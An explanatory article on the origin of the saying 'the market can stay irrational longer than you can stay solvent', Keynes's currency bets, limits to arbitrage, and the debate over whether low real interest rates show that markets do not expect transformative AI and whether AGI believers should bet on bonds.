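# "The market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent" and betting on AGI

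## The saying, its origin, and how a correct bet can ruin the bettor

Traders and investors use the saying "The market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent" to warn that someone who correctly spots a wrong price can still run out of money before the price corrects. People usually credit it to the economist John Maynard Keynes, almost certainly wrongly.

The saying also comes up in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that here mostly means transformative AI, or AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A change that large should move many prices, including interest rates, so a sceptic can ask people who expect AGI soon why they have not bet on it. Perhaps they do not really believe it, or perhaps they suspect that market prices reflect a better forecast than their own. Another possible answer, based on the saying,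 is that they may be right about AGI and right that prices are wrong, and still lose everything, because they can run out of money before prices move. How good that answer is depends mostly on the size of the bet and whose money is in it.

### Who said it

The earliest printing with a firm date is in a 1993 issue of *Forbes* magazine, where the financial analyst A. Gary Shilling told readers to remember that "markets can remain irrational a lot longer than you and I can remain solvent". Barry Popik, who collects early printings of sayings, puts the line on page 236 and guesses that the issue is from January. The quotation site WIST (2017) gives the date as 15 February 1993 and the title as "Scoreboard". Ritholtz (2019), in *Assume Nothing; Question Everything; Verify All*, also gives February, citing the website Quote Investigator. The February date is preferable because Popik's January date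 is a guess.

Shilling may not have coined the line. Jason Zweig, a journalist who worked at *Forbes* in those years, told Ritholtz that he remembered hearing it around the magazine in the late 1980s. In 1995, someone posting to a futures-trading newsgroup called it "an old trading saying" and did not mention Keynes. The earliest securely dated credits to Keynes are from 1999, on an investors' forum in January and in the *New York Times* in April. Popik's collection also includes a *Business Week* sentence, apparently from 1992, that credits Keynes. But Popik took it from Google Books, which is unreliable on magazine dates, and could not give the month, so it is weak evidence until someone finds the page.

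Keynes died in 1946, and nobody has explained the 47-year gap. His biographer Robert Skidelsky said in a 2003 e-mail that he believed the line was apocryphal. Donald Moggridge, who edited Keynes's collected writings, answered the same inquiry with "there is no evidence". Both replies appear in *Keynes*, a *Wall Street Journal* column by Zweig that also offered ten dollars for a primary source. Ritholtz reported that nobody seemed to have claimed the money as of 2019. The line still circulates as genuine. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) printed it in an article about Keynes's currency trading as something he "wrote", without saying where.

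The economist John Quiggin (2003), in *Chasing quotes*, had doubts about the wording too. He thought that the informal "you" did not sound like Keynes, and that the line answered an argument Keynes would never have encountered, that rational speculators stabilise markets. The second doubt is weak, because Keynes did encounter that argument and replied to it in print.

### What Keynes wrote, and what he lost

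In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that expert professionals mostly try to guess what the market will pay in a few months, so competition between them doesn't correct the errors of ignorant investors as one might expect. He didn't blame the experts, because if you think an investment is worth 30 but expect the market to value it at 20 three months from now, it is "not sensible" to pay 25 for it today.

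In that example, the buyer at 25 does worse than one who waits, but nobody borrows or goes bankrupt. Keynes turns to solvency two pages later, warning that an investor who means to ignore short-term swings "needs greater resources for safety" and should borrow less than others do, if at all. Together, the two passages contain the whole idea of the saying.

Keynes had learned the part about borrowing by losing money himself. According to *Quotable Keynes*, a handout on a Northwestern University faculty page, he coined the saying "on losing a speculative bet against the German mark in 1920", but the handout cites no source. The losses are real, and the story can be checked against two studies of his trading ledgers.

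Keynes began speculating in August 1919, as he was finishing *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, his attack on the Treaty of Versailles. He expected the treaty to wreck the finances of continental Europe, so he bet against the French franc, the Italian lira and later the German mark. He used forward contracts, agreements to deliver a currency on a later date at a price fixed in advance, which pay off if the currency has fallen by then. *The Speculative Consequences of the Peace* (Accominotti, Chambers and Morrison) reports that he typically had to put down only 10% of the sum at stake. In the spring of 1920 the continental currencies rose. *If You're So Smart* (Accominotti and Chambers, 2015) puts his loss in May at £20,806, more than ten times his annual income, and judges that he was probably very close to bankruptcy. A £5,000 loan from the financier Ernest Cassel and a broker's leniency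 in applying its own rules saved him. He went back to the same kind of bet in June, and by the time he stopped in 1927 he had a cumulative profit of £11,456.

So Keynes did live through what the saying describes, though he was rescued in the end. But the mark is an odd part of the story to single out. Some of his losses on it came from betting that it would rise. In January 1920 he bought marks and lost £1,230 in less than a week. He gave up his short position in July 1921, when he could no longer trade the currency, and so missed the hyperinflation that would have proved him right. Accominotti and colleagues find that he lost £4,354 on the mark overall. Their account does not include the famous line, but it does include a different remark that Keynes reportedly made, that nothing is more suicidal than "a rational investment policy in an irrational world".

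In the 1930s, Keynes bet that France and the Netherlands would have to devalue their currencies. They held out for years, and by the end of August 1936 he was down £5,990. Both countries devalued the next month, and he finished £8,164 ahead. Much like his 1920 bet, this one was early and lost money at first. But his wealth in the 1930s averaged more than £150,000, so the paper loss was about 4% of it, and he could afford to wait.

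### How a short seller runs out of money

The usual way to bet against a price is short selling, which means borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $50. A trader with $100 of savings borrows one share and sells it. The trader now has $200 in cash and owes one share, so the trader's wealth is $200 minus the share's price. If the price fell straight to $50, the trader would have $150.

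Instead, the price first doubles to $200. Buying back the share takes all the cash in the account, leaving the trader with nothing. The price then collapses to $50, as predicted, but too late for the trader to profit.

In practice the bet tends to end earlier, because whoever lent the share wants protection. Suppose the broker requires the trader's own wealth to stay above 30% of the share's current price. The trader's wealth falls below that level when the share reaches about $154. The broker then makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash. If the trader has none, the broker buys back the share, and the trader is left with $46. If the price jumps past $154 overnight, the trader is left with less, or in debt.

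A short position also grows as it loses money. Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own capital, and this trader started without any, with $100 of savings and $100 of stock sold short. When the share reaches $150, the trader has $50 left and owes $150 of stock, a ratio of three to one, without having placed another order. If somebody instead buys a share with savings, the position shrinks as it loses money, and no lender can force a sale.

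A second trader is equally right and also has $100, but shorts only a quarter of a share. Both traders face the same price path, and the table does not account for margin calls.

| Price of the share | Wealth after shorting $100 | Wealth after shorting $25 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (start) | $100 | $100 |
| $150 | $50 | $87.50 |
| $200 | $0 | $75 |
| $50 (end) | $0 | $112.50 |

In general, a trader who shorts *f* times their capital reaches zero when the price hits 1 + 1/*f* times its starting level. That is twice the starting level for the first trader and five times for the second. On Keynes's terms, with a deposit of a tenth of the position, *f* is 10, and a 10% rise uses up the deposit. The second trader's smaller short is safer but earns less, $12.50 instead of the $50 a full-sized short would have made if the trader had somehow held on.

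The economist Bryan Caplan thinks betting small largely solves the problem the saying describes. In *How to Stay Solvent Longer Than the Market Can Stay Irrational*, published on Econlib, he imagines a trader with $100,000 and a market that stands at 100 and is certain to fall to 50 eventually. Each year it either rises by 20% or crashes to 50, with even odds. A trader who shorts $100,000 every year is broke after five rises in a row. One who shorts $10,000 loses $2,000 in each year the market rises, and so would go broke only after fifty rises in a row. That trader earns $5,000 if the crash comes in the first year, $5,833 if it comes in the second and $6,528 if it comes in the third.

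Caplan also says the plan fails if the market doubles in a bad year instead of rising by a fifth. Each bad year then costs $10,000, and no crash can pay back that much, since a price cannot fall by more than 100%. The trader now loses money on average every year, despite being certain, and correct, that the price will end at 50. A small stake therefore protects against bad luck only if the bet is good on average, and knowing where the price will end up is not enough to tell whether it is.

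None of this is a reason to *own* the overpriced share, though many investors in a rising market take the saying as permission to join in. The fund manager John Hussman objects to that reading in *Misquoting Keynes* (2011). He points out that solvency "is always a function of debt", so a person who has borrowed nothing and stays out cannot go bankrupt because an overpriced share rises further. Quiggin also concluded that investors should avoid holding the bubble but not short it. Hussman adds that Keynes's heavy loss of 1937–38, nearly two-thirds of his money, came from shares he owned, apparently with borrowed money, as the market fell. As an answer to the question about AGI, then, the saying applies much better to a large short or a borrowed bet than to a modest purchase out of savings.

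### Why a wrong price can last

The core of the case against the saying is that a great many cautious traders might together move a price, even though one with a quarter of a share will not. The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. The economist Robert Shiller writes it as P = E(P\*), where P is today's price, P\* is the present value of the dividends the share will actually pay, and E is the best forecast that public information allows. Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, sets out the argument that this can hold even if some traders are irrational, as long as some rational traders practise arbitrage, which here means trading against wrong prices until they are right. This reasoning is behind the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?", which Accominotti and Chambers borrow from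 the economist Deirdre McCloskey for their title.

Economists call the replies to this "limits to arbitrage". The best known, *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), contrasts textbook arbitrage, which needs no capital and carries no risk, with real arbitrage, which needs capital, is usually risky, and is done by a small number of specialists investing other people's money. Suppose the second trader above is a fund manager. With the share at $200, the fund is down 25%. Each share sold short now stands to earn $150 instead of $50, but the clients see only the loss. They cannot tell a manager who is early from one who is wrong, so some of them withdraw their money, and the manager has to buy back stock to pay them, which pushes the price up further. Arbitrage can therefore fail in just the cases where prices are most wrong. Keeping positions small does not solve this, because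 the clients can leave long before the fund is insolvent.

A trader with no clients still has the other traders to worry about. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues modelled this in 1990. People who trade on mistaken beliefs may hold those beliefs more strongly tomorrow, and anyone who has to close a position before the price returns to its true value bears that risk. Knowing this, informed traders bet less than they otherwise would, and the error survives partly because it might get worse. (De Long, as it happens, also went looking for the Keynes quotation, and told Quiggin that he could find no source.)

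The remaining difficulty is timing. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a bubble that lasts even though every informed trader knows the price is too high, because bursting it takes many of them selling together and they cannot coordinate. The companion paper, *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), explains why each trader waits. Traders discover the error one after another, none knows how many others have seen it, and holding a position against the market costs money in the meantime. Each trader therefore tries to act shortly before the others do. A piece of news can then cause a crash much larger than the information in it would justify, because everyone sees it at once.

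There is evidence that professionals behave like this. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined hedge funds' holdings during the boom in technology shares around 2000. The funds were heavily invested in the boom and cut their holdings of particular stocks before those stocks fell, which suggests that they knew the stocks were overpriced. This supports the timing story more than the solvency one, because the funds made money by going along with a wrong price rather than going broke betting against it.

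Defenders of efficient markets can reply that profits which seem to reveal mispricing may be fair compensation for risk, as Keynes's own market illustrates. Accominotti and Chambers tested two currency-trading rules for the period between the wars, both simple enough to follow from a newspaper: buy currencies with high interest rates, or buy those that had recently risen. Before costs, the rules earned about 10% and 12% a year respectively over 1920–39, and in the 1920s they did better than Keynes. Limits to arbitrage could explain why competition did not erode these profits. But both rules also suffered severe losses, and the profits may have been no more than fair compensation for bearing them, the explanation Accominotti and Chambers lean towards. If so, there was no mispricing to correct. Theories of limited arbitrage explain how a wrong price can survive, but not how to recognise one,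 and the example of the trader simply assumed that he knew the share was worth $50.

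## The case that markets do not expect AGI soon, and that those who do should bet

Anyone who wants to bet that investors are wrong about AGI needs a price that depends on what investors expect. A prediction market could let people stake money on when AGI will arrive, but none covers advanced AI over long horizons, as the economist Basil Halperin complained in Justified Posteriors' *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview. Forecasting sites like Metaculus average people's guesses, but the forecasters don't risk money on them.

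In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, as a substitute. Their post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many readers worry about risks from AI. They argued that if investors thought transformative AI was likely within 30 years, long-term real rates would be high, whether investors expected the technology to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI that soon. Either investors were right, or they were wrong and someone who knew better could profit.

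The post has since become an academic paper, last revised in June 2026, and economists who study monetary policy now cite it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), for example, mention it in a paper on the natural (or neutral) rate of interest, which central banks try to estimate.

In this argument, transformative AI means either "aligned" AI, which acts in line with human values and makes the economy grow by 30% a year, or "misaligned" AI, which causes human extinction.

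### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

The argument starts from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption, both over the same period. The other two terms describe how people value having money later rather than now.

The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes both impatience and the chance of death. Suppose you think humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At a real interest rate of zero, you can borrow $10 today and expect to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. In this example from the post, borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. If everyone thought this way, everyone would want to borrow, so the rate would have to rise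 until some people were willing to lend.

The term σg is the effect of growth on the interest rate. Most people prefer a steady standard of living to being poor now and rich later, a preference known as consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less then. The parameter σ measures the strength of this effect. At σ = 1, doubling your consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to you, and each percentage point of growth adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

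Chow and colleagues use σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

This simple version assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give a version for uncertain growth, which in the notation used here is r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V, where V is the variance of growth. The last term lowers the rate because people save more when they might end up poor. AI that might make people either richer or poorer could therefore lower interest rates even if it raises growth on average. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, list several other models in which good news about AI lowers interest rates.

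Savings are no use to anyone after extinction, so expecting it can push interest rates up. But fear of a disaster that people survive can push rates down, because savings are especially useful then.

### How high rates should have been

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. This was the yield on inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS in the US, which directly measures the real rate because the bonds' payments rise with prices. The rate had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power if they held it to the end.

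To work out what the US rate would have been if investors expected transformative AI, Chow and colleagues used a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimates when computers will have enough processing power to match the human brain. Smoothed out, her forecast gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. In the model, if it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned and everyone dies, and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Until then, the economy grows by 1.8% a year.

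The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues collected.

A rough approximation, which is not in the post, gives almost the same result without the full model. Suppose money is worthless once transformative AI arrives. To a saver, arrival is then just like a default in which the borrower repays nothing. A bond with a 3% chance of such a default each year has to pay about three points of extra yield, so the rise in the interest rate should roughly equal the yearly chance of arrival. Cotra's probabilities average about 3.3% a year over the 30 years, and the model's increase is 3.1 points. The approximation also works for the other forecasts that Chow and colleagues tried:

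| Forecast for transformative AI | Average chance per year (approximation) | Rise in the 30-year real rate (model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| Cotra (about 45% by 2043) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

This also explains why the model's interest rate hardly depends on whether AI turns out well or badly. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume about 14 times as much as before, so at σ = 1 an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. People who expect that growth therefore have almost as little reason to save as people who expect to be dead. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

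The model's weakness is that even without AI, it gives an interest rate 1.2 percentage points above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues reply that simple models are known to overshoot, and that the difference AI makes is more informative than the level. That is reasonable when the difference is 6.5 or 13 points, but a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only 1.1 points, which is less than the model's error without AI. The method can therefore show whether investors are confident that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, but it can't distinguish a modest chance over a few decades from no chance. Chow and colleagues go further and conclude that investors do not expect even Cotra's timeline.

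### Do real rates follow growth in practice?

The Ramsey rule is standard theory, but economists testing it against data often found a weak or negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those economists measured real rates. Most subtracted a statistical estimate of expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. These estimates were usually based on past inflation, which is a poor guide when inflation is changing quickly.

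Inflation-linked bonds show real interest rates without a guess about future inflation, though they have existed for only a few decades. The post compares their yields with growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years, using data from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Faster growth generally followed higher yields. Taken literally, this pattern implies that the US, where the real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, would grow by an average of 2.6% a year over the next decade.

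Chow and colleagues warn against taking it that literally. The periods overlap, growth in the four countries moves together, and the data cannot show that expected growth caused the higher rates. Population ageing and other slow changes also affected interest rates at the time. No country in the sample grew at anything like 30% a year, so the argument about AI relies on extrapolating far beyond the data.

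The 2023 paper adds surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, who gave their expectations for growth and inflation over the next ten years. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. The link is statistically significant in nearly every version of the test, but growth expectations account for little of the movement in interest rates, at most a tenth when the paper compares changes in expectations with changes in rates. Chow and colleagues accept that the Ramsey rule is "unlikely to be the full story".

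Under the theory, the half-point response is an estimate of σ, so σ may be closer to 0.5 than to 1. Growth of 30% would then imply a real rate of 16% rather than 31%. But 16% is still more than three times the highest rate in the data, so the lower estimate doesn't suggest that investors expected explosive growth soon.

Evidence on extinction risk is harder to get, so the best available studies look at how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people in places that received it saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer than they thought. In a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, people who learned early that they carried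 the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies support the claim that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. They don't show that interest rates rise, because one person's lower saving has no effect on a national bond market. But expecting extinction ought to discourage saving more than expecting only one's own death, since extinction leaves no children to inherit the money.

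Fear of nuclear war would be a closer comparison, but the two versions of the argument give conflicting evidence. The post reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, while the 2023 paper describes surveys in which they saved more. It is safer not to rely on this evidence for either side.

### Why not look at stock prices?

Chow and colleagues think that the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers are a bad guide to when AI will arrive, mainly because aligned and misaligned AI push them in opposite directions. A company might earn enormous profits from aligned AI, but its shares would be worth nothing if misaligned AI killed everyone. An investor who takes both outcomes seriously might therefore pay no more for the shares than a sceptic would.

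Even if AI goes well, the profits may not reach today's shareholders. A government might nationalise the winning company, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. It might also be a private firm whose shares nobody can buy on the stock market.

Faster growth can even lower stock prices. A share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate, and faster growth raises both the profits and the rate. In the textbook case where dividends grow forever at rate g and the interest rate is r, the share price is the next dividend divided by r − g. Under the Ramsey rule, r − g equals ρ + (σ − 1)g, so faster growth lowers the share price if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, and Chow and colleagues do not rely on their own estimate of about a half. Interest rates avoid the problem because faster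 growth raises them at any positive σ.

Inequality could weaken the signal from interest rates too. If only a small elite in Silicon Valley expects to become rich, everyone else still has good reason to save. Chow and colleagues answer that asset prices depend on wealth rather than the number of people, so a rich minority that stops saving could raise rates by itself. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

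The wealth argument works only if the people who own most of the wealth today expect to gain from AI. If wealthy investors worry that AI will ruin their businesses, they may save more. The point about shared benefits is also less certain than it sounds, because total output can grow very fast while wages stagnate.

### Change your forecast or place a bet

According to Chow and colleagues, people who expect transformative AI soon can therefore either trust the market and lengthen their timelines, or decide that the market is wrong and act on that belief.

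They think trusting the market is a sensible starting point, and they give two examples of investors inferring a lot from little information. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any official finding. In 1954, after the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests, lithium producers' shares rose by 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

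But both stories are about particular companies and events that had already happened, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might arrive in 20 years. Halperin has since acknowledged, in Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, that wrong prices are harder to correct when a bet takes years to pay off. His example is election betting, where hopeless candidates can keep absurdly good odds four years before the vote because betting against them ties up money until then. The same limits to arbitrage affect a 30-year bond for much longer than an election bet.

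Low rates could mean that investors don't expect transformative AI, but they could also mean that the formula linking AI to interest rates is wrong, in which case timelines could be short and markets still efficient. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, because any test of whether a price is right also tests the theory used to calculate the right price. The post mentions the problem but still presents a choice between long timelines and inefficient markets.

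The post suggests that people who think the market is wrong bet on real rates rising. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new bonds pay more, so someone could short a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. By this measure, a fund with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three points. The actual loss would be smaller, because each further rise in yield takes less off the price. For example, a single payment due in 20 years would lose about 44% of its value if its yield went from 1.6% to 4.6%.

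Chow and colleagues estimate that such bets could be worth $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Privately held Treasuries were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise in rates would cut their value by about 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left to run account for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates. If rates rose only on those bonds, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which they round down to $1 trillion. A group of traders could not win everything bondholders would lose, because heavy short selling would push prices down before the traders had finished placing their bets.

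Chow and colleagues also admit that the trade is risky. Rates could fall before they rise, leaving the trader without the cash to keep the position open, which is the risk the saying describes. Or AI could kill everyone so suddenly that bond prices never adjust and the trade never pays out. They think few people can use this second scenario as a reason not to bet, because it requires both a very sudden takeover and investors who notice nothing beforehand.

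Their other suggestion, which they call "impatient philanthropy", is to borrow now at low rates and spend the money early, for example on AI safety research. The benefit comes from having the money before transformative AI arrives, so it doesn't depend on the market ever correcting itself. A long loan at a fixed rate also avoids margin calls if interest rates fall. But the borrower still has to repay it if AI takes longer than expected, so a person who borrows too much can go broke this way too.

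### The argument in 2026

Halperin restated his position in another podcast interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). By then, the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range, and far below what it would be if investors believed what many people in San Francisco believe about AI. He thought investors were not expecting radical change in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even 20.

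He thought interest rates should rule out the possibility that investors expect growth of 30% a year, and probably 10%, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected 5%. He attributed most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation, and added that AI companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres was probably also pushing rates up. If so, AI would be raising rates even if nobody expected explosive growth.

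Suppose, though, that expectations of transformative AI caused the whole rise of 1.15 points since the end of 2022. In the original model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have about that effect. The rise is still far below the 6.5 points that the model gave for an even chance within ten years.

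## The case for expecting AGI soon and not betting on it

Someone who expects AGI soon but has not bet on it might give any of three reasons. They could go broke before the bet paid off, they could have no use for the money when it did, or the people who agree with them could have too little money to move the price. People debating AI often treat these reasons as one, but the saying is only about the first. They also make its argument more often than they quote it. Chow and colleagues, for example, warn of the danger in the ordinary language of trading risk.

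### Going broke first

Chow and colleagues suggested shorting LTPZ, a bond fund with a duration of about 20. If real yields fell by two percentage points, the fund would gain roughly 40%, and someone who had shorted an amount equal to their savings would lose roughly 40% of those savings.

The true loss would be larger, because duration understates price gains and overstates price falls. For a single payment due in 20 years, a two-point fall in the yield, from 1.6% to −0.4%, raises the price by 49%, while a three-point rise lowers it by only 44%. A trader who shorted bonds worth three times their savings would have nothing left after the yield fell by about one and a half points, and the broker would make a margin call before then.

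Yields do move that much. The 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, which was good for anyone already short, but an equal fall would have ruined the trader with the threefold short. Yields could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession, even if the trader's forecast about AI was correct.

Waiting costs money too. A short seller has to pay the lender of the fund's shares any income the bonds produce, plus a borrowing fee. The cash from the sale earns some interest, but brokers often keep that interest when the account is small.

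The usual reply is to bet less. Shorting with a quarter of one's savings cuts the 49% loss to about 12%, which most people could survive. But the three-point rise would then earn 11%, perhaps after many years.

Another reply is to use an investment with a capped loss. Chow and colleagues list three funds that do the shorting themselves, so the buyer can lose only the purchase price and never gets a margin call. One of the funds doubles the bet and another triples it. They calculate that the threefold fund would give a "mouth-watering" 162% return if yields rose by three percentage points.

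The actual return could differ from that figure because such funds reset their bets every day, so their returns depend on the path of prices as well as the end point. Suppose bonds rise by 10% one day and return to their old price the next. The threefold fund loses 30% and then gains 27%, which leaves it down 11%. Put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, also cap the loss. But they expire, and somebody who spends 2% of their savings on them every year will have spent about 18% after ten years without a payout.

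So the danger of ruin is a good reason to avoid a large or leveraged bet, but a poor reason to avoid a small, unleveraged one. That safer bet would be slow and not very profitable, so a person with better uses for their savings could reasonably skip it.

### Having no use for the winnings

If transformative AI brings either extinction or explosive growth, a contract that pays $100 the day after it arrives is worth nothing now, even if everyone knows that AI is coming. By the time the contract pays, its owner will be dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. Nobody would want to hold it on the last day, so nobody would buy it the day before to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present.

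Unlike this contract, a bond short pays as soon as yields rise, which could happen years before AGI arrives. But under the theory in the previous section, yields rise when people save less. Even a billionaire who expects the world to end cannot spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings, so a very large number of people would have to change their plans. The short seller is therefore betting that other people will come to expect AGI early enough for the profits to be worth having. Someone can be sure that AGI will arrive within five years and have no idea whether other people will expect it in time.

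Trevor Chow, replying to critics on the forum as tmychow, argues that this objection would rule out ever betting against a market, because every trade on a wrong price depends on the price eventually moving. He adds that many people in finance are already thinking about AGI, and that critics need to explain why this trade differs from any other.

Someone who buys an underpriced share collects the dividends even if no other investor ever agrees that it was cheap. Someone who shorts bonds can also profit without anyone changing their mind beforehand, because interest rates would jump once growth did, and cash from the sale would then earn far more than the old bonds pay. But that money would arrive after transformative AI, when on these assumptions it would be nearly useless, so the short seller, unlike the share buyer, needs other investors to change their minds before then.

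How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI arrives. If investors first see several years of rapidly growing AI revenue, yields have plenty of time to move. Chow likewise recommends the short only to people who think the market will catch on well before transformative AI arrives, and he recommends saving less or borrowing more to anyone who expects transformative AI soon.

The assumption that everyone ends up dead or rich is also doubtful. AI might replace most workers while ownership of companies stays as it is, which would make savings more valuable than ever. Anyone who fears this has a strong reason to bet on AI, but owning shares in companies that stand to profit would be a better way to do it. Chow accepts that AI shares could be a good way to make money from short timelines, though he thinks they are a poor guide to the market's forecast.

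Borrowing to spend now avoids the problem of useless winnings, but the debt becomes a burden if the borrower's expectations are wrong. They still have to repay it if AGI is late, or if AGI arrives and they don't share in the wealth.

An example suggests how cautious the borrower should be. Suppose a person has $1 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will end after five years. Suppose also that each doubling of spending is worth the same to them, which is the σ = 1 case from the previous section. If there were no risk of the world ending, they would spend $20,000 a year. With the risk, their best plan is to spend about $36,000 a year for five years and then, if they survive, about $18,000 a year.

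Switching to that plan is worth about as much to them as a permanent 3% raise. If they overreact and spend half the money in the first five years, they have only $11,000 a year left for the other 45, which is as bad for them as a permanent 17% cut. So even someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within five years gains little by spending early, and could lose quite a lot by spending too much.

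This counts less against borrowing to fund AI safety research, because that spending might improve the odds of survival and its value doesn't depend on the borrower enjoying it.

### Having too little money to move the price

Finally, the market might be wrong because the investors who expect AGI have too little money to correct it. One estimate in the forum debate was that investors who expect AGI by the 2030s, and invest accordingly, control less than $1 trillion. If they put it all into chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers, they could afford only a small fraction of those industries. As prices rose, the much larger group of investors who don't expect AGI would sell to them. Bond prices are even harder to move, because the bond market is far bigger.

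Chow and colleagues object that prices don't depend on how many investors hold a view. They argue that the best-informed traders trade the most because they have the most to gain, and that a price can also jump without much trading if everyone accepts the same news. They cite the rise in lithium shares after the hydrogen bomb tests as an example of a market reflecting something few people knew. The reply is that a price jumps without trading only if nobody wants to take the other side. Most investors had no strong opinion about lithium, but many think AGI soon is unlikely and would happily sell at a higher price.

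This seems to explain how a wrong price could last, but it doesn't justify staying out of the market. If a small group is correct and can't move the price, each member can keep buying at a bargain. Repeated success would also make the group richer and more influential. Too little capital is a reason not to bet only when combined with another problem, such as the price staying wrong until AI arrives and the winnings are useless, or staying wrong for so long that the cost of waiting wipes out the profit.

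### What the bond short would have earned

A trader who followed the advice in January 2023 caught part of the rise in real yields but missed the part that came in 2022. The 10-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it had reached 2.91%, up 1.06 points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). So it was about 1.85% in early December 2025, only a quarter of a point higher than when the trade began, and four-fifths of the rise came in the fourth year. The 30-year real yield also started at 1.6% but rose sooner, reaching 2.75% by March 2026.

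The 30-year figures imply that the price of a fund like LTPZ fell about 20% by March 2026. If long-term yields rose as much as the 10-year yield over the whole period, the price fell about 23% by December. Someone who had shorted an amount equal to their savings would have made a little over a fifth of those savings before costs, or around 5% a year.

The costs depend on who the trader is. A professional collects interest on the cash from the sale, so the net cost is roughly the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. According to EconoTimes' figures, ordinary 10-year Treasuries yielded 0.2 percentage points more than two-year ones in December 2026 and about 0.6 points more a year earlier. With gaps of that size, waiting four years costs one to two and a half percentage points plus borrowing fees, and the trader keeps most of the profit.

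A small investor whose broker keeps the interest pays the whole yield instead. At roughly 4% a year, that is 16 points over four years, which leaves about 7 of the 23.

The choice of bond also mattered. A 10-year inflation-linked bond has a duration of about nine, so a short of that bond gained only about 2% in price over the first three years. The small investor had paid out about 12% by then and was down about 10%. Even after the rise in 2026, they would still have been down about 4%, despite correctly predicting that real yields would go up. The loss may have been worse at times, since a few readings taken years apart don't show the lows between them.

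On these figures, none of these traders would have gone bankrupt without borrowing. But a professional's profit of about 5% a year is modest for a bet that Chow and colleagues presented as a chance to "get rich or die trying". Yields can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How some real bets went

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training AI from human feedback, is one of the few people known to have made the bond bet. Chow and colleagues report that he said publicly he was short 30-year government bonds, but they don't give the bet's size, date or result. If he held the position through 2022, he did well, because a two-percentage-point rise in yields cuts the price of a payment due in 20 years by about a third.

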